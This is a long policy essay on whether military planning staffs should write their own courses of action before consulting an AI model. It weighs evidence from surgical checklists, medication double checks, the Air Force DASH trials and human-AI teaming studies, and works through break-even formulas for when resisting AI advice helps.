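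The closest parallel to an unaided draft is the storyboard, an illustrated slide that junior leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan had to make after each incident. One captain, who sometimes had only four hours between missions, was pasting new incidents into old slides after a couple of months. According to a senior officer, some people stopped reporting contact with the enemy to avoid making a storyboard, so headquarters received less information. A rule requiring unaided drafts could also leave headquarters less informed if officers began to hide their use of the model.

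Wong and Gerras attribute much of this to ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer who signs for a counselling session that never took place may feel uneasy the first time, but after many such signatures sees signing as routine paperwork. The people who received the reports often knew they were inaccurate because they had written similar ones themselves.

The monograph doesn't estimate how common false reports were, and the officers were not chosen at random. But an Army War College study had described widespread inaccurate reporting as early as 1970. The officers said they took more care over reports whose purpose they understood, such as a request to evacuate a casualty, and over information that a commander would use for a decision. Officers will probably treat an unaided draft that is filed unread the way they treated the storyboards.

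### What happened to surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has the team pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. In a pilot study of eight hospitals, published in 2009, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after they introduced the checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

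*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, before and after each hospital adopted a surgical safety checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could be chance, and the complication rate hardly changed (3.86 and 3.82 percent). From July 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations.

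In *When checklists work and when they don't*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop the checklist, replied that the study was too small and too early to detect a real benefit. He also criticised Ontario for not requiring team training. His point about size has some force, because the results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. Even so, that range makes a benefit as large as the pilot's very unlikely. As for timing, Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

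Gawande's other objection was that hospitals' own reports don't show whether teams really used the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* carried a similar warning. Gawande, Urbach and colleagues, and Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* cite figures from elsewhere that support him:

| Place | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nearly all hospitals reported adopting it | Teams followed the critical elements in 9% of cases |
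| One US hospital | 97.6% compliance | Audio recordings showed precise use 73.6% of the time |
| One Dutch hospital | Mandatory | Teams completed it fully in 39% of operations |

A systematic review, *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90 percent of operations but performed the last stage less than half the time. By then the operation is over and people want to leave. In a headquarters, the staff compares its own draft with the AI's at a similar moment, when it already has a plan it could use.

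Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, watched 51 operations at a large Ontario hospital to find out why recorded compliance was so high. Nurses often ticked every box before the surgeon made the first cut. They said the final debrief never happened, yet its box was always ticked. If a nurse left it blank, an error report could arrive weeks later, when nobody remembered the operation. The form offered "no" as an answer, but most nurses didn't see it as a real option.

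The nurses had to certify something that surgeons controlled, and some surgeons reacted badly to questions. A headquarters would repeat this mistake if it had a captain certify that a colonel had written a draft before opening the model. The colonel should sign instead, and nobody should get into trouble for reporting that they did not draft first.

By 2019, the dispute had shifted to whether support could make a mandate work. *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, by David Urbach, Justin Dimick and colleagues, set out both sides. Gawande and Alex Haynes pointed to Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39 percent during a carefully supported programme, and to South Carolina, where they fell by 22 percent at hospitals that completed a voluntary one. Urbach and Dimick answered that hospitals able to complete such a programme differ from others in many ways, and that South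 Carolina as a whole showed no effect. Coaching and training probably help, but these comparisons don't show how much. Similarly, a military unit that conscientiously drafts its own plan before seeing the AI's advice may have been a better unit to begin with.

### Double checks and alerts

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines independently, without being steered by the first nurse's answer. In a study that Johanna Westbrook and colleagues reported in 2021, observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, but the second nurse worked independently on only 36, or 1 percent. For 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers called a "primed" check.

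This is the nearest medical equivalent to writing an "unaided" draft after looking at the model's. There were still two nurses at the bedside, but they no longer checked independently, which was what gave the procedure its value. When double-checking was required, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors, but when nurses chose to double-check without having to, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. These nurses may have chosen cases in which a check was especially useful, or they may have been more careful in general. Each check took about 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

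People who get too many warnings start dismissing them without much thought, a problem known as alert fatigue. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many alerts don't apply to the patient, so overriding them is often right, but the habit can carry over to alerts that matter. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders dropped by 30 percent for each additional reminder during a visit.

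The same could happen if a staff must give a written reason for every difference between its draft and the model's. If there are forty differences, officers will write "noted" beside most of them, including important ones such as a difference about the enemy reserve.

### Enforcing the rule

The most direct remedy is to lock the model until the staff has filed a draft. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a similar lock on drug orders in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians, published in 2010. When a clinician tried to combine a blood thinner with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous, the software blocked the order almost completely. Clinicians dropped the order after 57 percent of these blocks, compared with 14 percent of similar cases under the usual procedure. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the lock had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

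A lock on a planning model would therefore need an emergency override that records who used it and why. The lock would also have to cover every model on the network. Even then, it could only confirm that a file existed, and officers could still skip the thinking, as some doctors did in the GPT-4 trial.

Time stamps take almost no effort and delay nobody. They need to cover the staff's queries to the model as well as its draft, because a draft filed at 10:45 is weak evidence that the staff worked first if someone asked the model for a COA at 10:15. Such records can't be assumed to exist. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, the US military said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024.

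Monitoring may also lose its effect. Bradley Staats and colleagues studied electronic monitoring of hand-washing in 71 hospital units. Compliance rose at first but later declined, and when monitoring stopped, compliance fell below its initial level. A headquarters that relies on logs may have to continue logging indefinitely.

Sampled audits check the quality of the draft. Wong and Gerras recommend sampling for minor requirements instead of an officer's signature. For example, in *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018), independent observers at an Austrian university hospital watched teams use the checklist, rated them on a four-point scale, and reported possible improvements after each day of auditing. In a headquarters, an officer from outside the plans cell could ask the planner to explain her draft from memory and say which alternatives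 she rejected.

The audit sample can be small. If a fifth of all drafts are empty, an auditor who can recognise them has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At 20 minutes each, ten audits take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The hospital evidence shows that audits reveal empty compliance, but there is less evidence that they correct it. If the results go into officers' evaluations, planners will do little more than prepare for the audit.

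Naming who is responsible for each step seems to help. Jain and colleagues gave members of operating teams responsibility for particular checklist items, along with a memory aid and training. The teams completed 27 percent of items in 45 operations before the change and 77 percent in 59 operations after it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the named roles rather than the memory aid or training, but assigning one officer to write the assumptions and another to sketch the scheme takes only a minute.

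Planted errors address the problem of long runs of good drafts. Airports already use software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In a later experiment, Wolfe's team found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people notice rare ones afterwards. The experiment tested how people search pictures, and a false assumption in a plan is harder to see than an object in a picture. Planting errors during a real operation would be reckless, since a tired staff might miss one and put it in the order. Planting them in an exercise requires only that an experienced officer take the time to write plausible errors and keep a list of them.

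To spread the burden, a different officer could write the unaided draft for each order while the others work with the model. In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored an automated system better after briefly doing its job by hand, which suggests that an occasional turn is useful. But some officers will write much weaker drafts than others, and weak drafts are easy to dismiss.

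Bach and colleagues recommend using safeguards periodically rather than constantly, and research on double checks and alerts also supports using them less often. A headquarters could require a full draft only for major decisions, such as where to make the main effort. If each draft takes 45 minutes, a staff that writes one order a day would spend more than five hours a week drafting if the rule covered every order. Limiting the rule to one major decision a week would save four and a half hours. However, a seemingly minor decision could still matter, as a routine choice of supply route might if the enemy is waiting along it.

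The commander's own habits probably matter most, though the evidence for this is indirect. A commander who asks at every briefing what the staff thought before they opened the model gives officers a reason to have an answer, and the question takes only a minute or two. The answer also has to affect his decision sometimes. Locks and audits will do little good if he begins the day by reading out the model's COA or praises whichever staff finishes first.

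### Can people check AI output at operational speed?

In 2026 the US debate about human oversight centred on targeting, where decisions come much faster than in planning. It became more urgent after an American strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people. According to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, later reporting suggests that outdated intelligence, rather than AI, was probably to blame. But US forces had struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and there were strong signs that AI was helping to select them.

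If each target needed a 30-minute independent check, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 officers each working one 12-hour shift. That is a lot of officers, but not impossible. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war, in which case they had more time to decide than the rate of strikes suggests. A 30-minute check becomes impossible when targets appear and disappear within minutes.

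Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control when AI leaves so little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security likewise argues that officers who are nominally in charge may defer to the machine, especially under pressure. However, the retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, distinguished between AI that supports finding and striking targets and AI that controls the process. That distinction blurs in practice if officers approve whatever the AI recommends.

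A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This resembles the independent double check and could fail in the same way, with officers glancing at the second source already expecting it to match the AI's output. The second source also has to be current. If outdated intelligence did cause the school strike, checking the target against the same old records would have confirmed the mistake.

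One expert who supports legislation, quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), warns that the executive branch can have Defense Department directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without Congress. A unit's drafting rule is even easier to set aside, since the commander who wrote it can suspend it simply by saying so.

Time pressure is a weaker excuse for skipping mandated procedures in planning than in targeting. A headquarters with most of a day to plan, like the brigade at Fort Polk, can usually find time to draft the main decision without AI. It could also decide during planning how officers will check targets once the operation begins, including which sources count as independent and what to do when there is no time to consult them.

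## Whether to resist when the AI's draft is better

Moving towards better advice is good judgment. The countermeasures all reduce the influence of an AI's draft, so they can make the plan worse when that draft is better than anything the staff would have written.

For a single number, there is a formula for how far to move. If the officer's errors and the model's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight of advice that gives the smallest squared error on average is:

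best weight = (officer's typical error)² / [(officer's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²]

If a logistics officer is typically off by 20 truckloads and the model by 10, the best weight to give the model's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. An officer who starts at 40 and then reads the model's estimate of 80 should therefore settle on 72. If she stops at 60, she has given the model a weight of 0.5, which is too low, even though it might look like anchoring.

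### The Nellis trial

The Air Force has directly compared courses of action (COAs) produced by machines and humans. Six companies and an in-house team tested AI tools in Las Vegas in September 2025, during the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH 3). Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain faced problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

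*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account (Henley, Nellis Air Force Base, 5 January 2026), reports that the AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid.

Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the trials, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company whose tool scored 97 percent had put all the briefing data, including the spreadsheets and written guidance, into a form the tool could use. The human planners had the same briefing of about 20 pages but often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The organisers deliberately gave them one hour to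 solve stressful problems outside their normal training. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare.

Some of these conditions are realistic. Staffs at war also face unfamiliar problems under stress, where a tool that retains every page has an advantage. The prepared data is harder to reproduce in the field, because reports arrive in many formats and someone has to convert them before the tool can start. The trial also compared the best of several tools with human planners in general, and Henley does not give the other tools' scores or the best human team's.

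Viability was the only standard of quality. Richards and Arrington explain it as whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. This is close to the feasibility test that every COA has to pass, and software can check much of it. Viability doesn't measure whether a plan would beat an opponent, or which of two viable plans is better. A crossing at the northern bridge could be viable and still fail because the enemy expects it.

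According to Ohlund, none of the companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and generating COAs is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If a tool did each step correctly 97 percent of the time and any mistake spoiled the plan, only 67 percent of its plans would be sound (0.97¹³). Success at one step therefore doesn't guarantee a sound plan. Human errors would accumulate in the same way, so the calculation doesn't favor human planners.

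### What a second draft would add

In DASH 2, an earlier trial in the series, the AI tools produced 10 COAs in about 8 seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce 3. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. In DASH 3, people added the weather by hand, as airfield closures or delays, so the 97 percent from that trial may be a poor guide to such errors.

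The Department of War reported that the DASH 2 software was about as accurate as the human planners. It added that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

An independent human draft is most useful when the machine often fails and the staff often succeeds in the same cases. At the DASH 3 rates, the machine's COA would fail 3 times in 100. If the staff's failures were independent of the machine's, the staff would have a viable COA in 48 percent of those cases, or about 1.4 times in 100 overall. On the same assumption, if the machine and the staff were each right 70 percent of the time, the staff would have a viable COA when the machine didn't 21 times in 100.

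Both calculations assume that the staff can tell which draft is viable. They suggest that 19 minutes of drafting would have made a viable plan only slightly more likely in DASH 3, but much more likely with a tool whose drafts are viable 70 percent of the time. A software update could move a headquarters from one situation to the other without its officers noticing.

More recent trials have reported speed and workload but not the quality of the plans. In May 2026 the Air Force linked several companies' tools so that one identified what was happening, another matched forces to it and a third generated COAs. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* (2026). The Air Force was still analysing the data. *DAF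 Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later two-week trial, whose lead researcher cited data on the operators' workload.

### The break-even point

Let a be the AI's accuracy, g a countermeasure's gain where the AI is wrong, and l its loss where the AI is right. The measure improves decisions on average only while:

(1 − a) × g > a × l

Rearranging this gives the break-even accuracy:

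a = g / (g + l)

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing raised participants' accuracy at choosing the right ingredient to remove by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. The gain and loss would cancel out if the AI were right about 79 percent of the time (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.05)). The experiment's AI was right 75 percent of the time, just below that point.

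If the gain and loss stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, forcing would have these effects:

| AI's accuracy | Gained where the AI is wrong | Lost where it is right | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 points | 2.5 points | +7.0 |
| 75% | 4.8 points | 3.8 points | +1.0 |
| 90% | 1.9 points | 4.5 points | −2.6 |
| 97% | 0.6 points | 4.9 points | −4.3 |

These figures only illustrate the method, because forcing scored one point higher overall than ordinary AI help, which could be due to chance. The break-even would be 75 percent if the forcing score had been one point lower, and about 84 percent if one point higher.

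The choice of score matters even more. When both the ingredient and its replacement had to be right, cognitive forcing raised scores by 6 points where the AI was wrong and lowered them by about 4.7 where it was right. By that score, forcing helps overall only if the AI is right less than about 56 percent of the time. The AI in the experiment was right more often than that, so forcing did slightly more harm than good. Planning a river crossing is more like this stricter task, because a plan needs several sound choices at once.

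People also change their behaviour as they learn how good an AI is. Those who know that a model is very accurate may rely on it more despite the forcing step, so they would reject less of its good advice. They may also stop checking its work, in which case the step would catch fewer errors.

To use the formula, a headquarters would need to know the model's accuracy on the kind of question being asked. Exercises can provide an estimate, but not quickly. If a model scores about 79 percent on 20 questions, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. With 100 questions it is still about 8 points, and by then the vendor may have released a new version.

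### People with AI against the better of the two alone

The next question is whether people and AI together do better than whichever is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations:

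| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was better than people at a task, people and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone. One group of researchers ran the same kind of experiment on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the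 AI.

"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because researchers can identify the better one after seeing the results, while a headquarters has to choose before the battle. Still, if a headquarters has good evidence that a model is better at a task, there is no reason in these results to expect that adding a person will improve the answer.

The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and slightly better on creating content (+0.19). The gain in creation was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two task types was. COA development is mostly creation and COA approval is a decision, so people may add more when they help write a plan than when they only approve or reject it. Most of these experiments predate the language models that planners now use.

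Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) read the same data more hopefully in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 studies in their reanalysis, first released in December 2025, had told participants whether their answers were right. The typical experiment had one session, 30 trials and no practice, so people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

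Studies with such feedback showed an average gain of 0.12 over the better partner, and studies without it showed a loss of 0.17. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its answers (a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without), but only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too.

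Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments also suggest that feedback helps, since people who received it along with a reward rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers. But Berger and colleagues point out that feedback teaches little when it is late or noisy. In war it is usually both, and a plan's success can depend on luck or on the enemy making a bigger mistake.

### Radiologists who did not gain from a better AI

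In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Measured against the diagnoses of a panel of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

Even so, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4 percent. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they were confidently negative for a disease and reduced it when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident, often correctly, that a patient did not have the disease.

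Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes behind this. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own, where 1 would be full weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Planners could easily make the second mistake. Suppose the intelligence section and the model each estimate a 70 percent chance that the enemy reserve will stay in the south. If they started from even odds and used independent evidence, the combined probability would be about 84 percent. If both relied on the same reconnaissance report, it would still be 70 percent. A staff that follows a better model for the wrong reason can therefore become too confident.

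Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement usually gives a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even when missing a disease was very harmful, radiologists took part in only about half of the cases, and mostly without AI. A headquarters doing the same might let the model produce the march tables while intelligence officers judge the enemy's intentions without it.

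A course of action is harder to divide, because the march table depends on where the main effort goes. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI. The radiologists in their study received a probability, while a planner can ask a language model for its assumptions and change them.

### Plans have no score before the battle

Using the break-even formula requires knowing when the AI is right, but nobody can score a plan before the battle. Viability is the closest available measure, and it covers only part of what makes a plan good. Since the staff can't be sure that the AI's draft is better, keeping a human draft seems sensible.

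However, the staff's draft has no score either. Officers may feel surer of it because they know how they reached it, but the experiments on how people cling to their first answers give little reason to trust that feeling. Not knowing which draft is better is a reason to have both and test them in the war game, but it isn't a reason to prefer the staff's.

Some parts of a plan can be scored, and how well AI does on them depends on the tool. In the War College game described by Wilcox and Metcalf, a general-purpose language model failed to account for resource limits. They also report that in experiments with Army staff officers, such models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about terrain and retaining information over long exchanges. The best Nellis tool did well on fuel, timing and routes after its developers had prepared the data. On fuel, a headquarters should therefore be much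 more willing to follow a purpose-built tool than a general chatbot, at least until it has tested the chatbot's current version.

Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI cannot deal with a truly new situation because it works from patterns in past data. Their evidence is an exercise in which the model never mentioned Taiwan. The officers missed it too, so the exercise doesn't show that people cope better with the unexpected.

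### An enemy who expects the best plan

Unlike a disease, an enemy can anticipate how it will be fought. It can use a similar model to predict a staff's plan, or plant false signs for the staff's model to pick up, so the plan that looks best on paper can become the worst one to carry out.

Suppose the attacker's chances of success depend on where the enemy places its reserve, as in these invented figures:

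| | Enemy reserve at the bridge | Enemy reserve at the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at the northern bridge | 40% | 90% |
| Cross at the southern ford | 70% | 30% |

If the enemy's reserve is equally likely to be at the bridge or the ford, an attack over the bridge succeeds 65 percent of the time and one over the ford 50 percent, so a model should recommend the bridge. But an enemy that expects this recommendation will put its reserve at the bridge, and the attacker's chance of success there falls to 40 percent. In game theory, the attacker's safest policy is to choose at random, taking the bridge four times in nine, which gives a 57 percent chance of success wherever the reserve goes.

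An independent human draft could make a staff harder for the enemy to predict, but only if it differs from the model's. The staff could instead ask the model for several strong COAs and let the commander choose among them in a way the enemy cannot know. The enemy would also have to guess the facts and instructions the staff gave the model, which is much harder than guessing the model's general tendencies.

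Deception is harder to counter. If the enemy has parked dummy vehicles in the south, the model and the officers may both conclude that the reserve is there. A separate draft helps only if the officers use other evidence or treat the same reports more suspiciously than the model does. Asking what the enemy would want the staff to believe may be more useful than writing a complete second plan.

### Keeping skill and responsibility

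Officers who never plan without a model may lose the ability to do so, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. Richards and Arrington warn that a headquarters could also lose too much expertise and redundancy, leaving it vulnerable when the enemy cuts its network links or it loses a section chief in a crisis. Unaided drafting is therefore useful even when the AI's draft is better, because it gives the staff practice at working without the model, which they may soon have to do.

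Staffs can practice drafting without AI in training, though, and follow the better plan in combat. Using a worse plan to keep officers in practice would put soldiers at risk. If a unit is deployed for many months with few exercises, it can compromise by drafting minor decisions without AI, since a slightly worse answer there does little harm. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier suggestion to require unaided drafts only for major decisions, which was meant to guard against anchoring rather than to maintain skill.

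Wilcox and Metcalf also want staff officers to "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome affected them personally. They argue that people should think a problem through before consulting an AI about it. The recall results in Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment give this some support.

But the commander answers for the plan whoever drafted it, and he would also have to answer for rejecting a better one. If the model's plan would have led to 20 casualties and the staff's plan leads to 40, the commander cannot justify choosing the staff's plan by saying that officers wrote it. To take responsibility for a plan, the commander and staff must understand it well enough to defend it and to change it when something goes wrong. Writing a draft is one way to gain that understanding, and questioning the model's draft closely may be another. No experiment has compared the two methods with military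 staffs.

### The best average or the worst case

The break-even formula treats every mistake as equally serious, which suits routine decisions. If the staff chooses a supply route every day and a wrong choice loses an hour, the staff should use whatever method is right most often. Resisting a model that is right 97 percent of the time will probably cause more mistakes than it prevents.

A decision that could lose a brigade is different. Let k be the cost of following a wrong draft divided by the cost of rejecting a right one. The measure then pays while:

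(1 − a) × g × k > a × l

Let k be the harm of following a wrong draft divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. With the gain and loss from the meal experiment, a forcing step is worthwhile if k is above about 2.4 for a 90 percent accurate AI, or about 8.5 for a 97 percent accurate one. If following a wrong draft would lose a battalion and rejecting a right one would cause a three-hour delay, k could be far higher than that. For a convoy's march table, k might be 2, which is below both thresholds.

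This calculation supports caution about rare failures, but anyone can abuse it to justify resisting any model by imagining a large enough disaster. The staff's own plan can also end in disaster, so k should reflect what would happen if the staff used that plan instead. Rejecting good advice also does harm that is easy to overlook, such as a few more casualties in each operation that nobody traces back to the decision.

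Guarding against the worst case doesn't always require a second plan. If the main danger is that tanks will sink into the riverbed, an engineer's inspection of the ford would help more than another COA. A separate draft is most useful against failures that nobody has thought to check for.

A staff can also write its own draft first and still use the AI's if it is better, though the drafting takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did better on actionable decisions, but many who answered first also improved their answers after seeing the AI's. The staff could write a short COA, compare it with the model's, adopt the model's if it holds up in the war game, and keep its own as a fallback.

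The fallback should still work if a key assumption in the model's plan turns out to be wrong. For example, if the model's plan depends on the enemy reserve staying in the south, the staff's version should work when the reserve moves north. The staff can then accept the model's plan for the most likely case and agree in advance which scout report would make them switch to their own.
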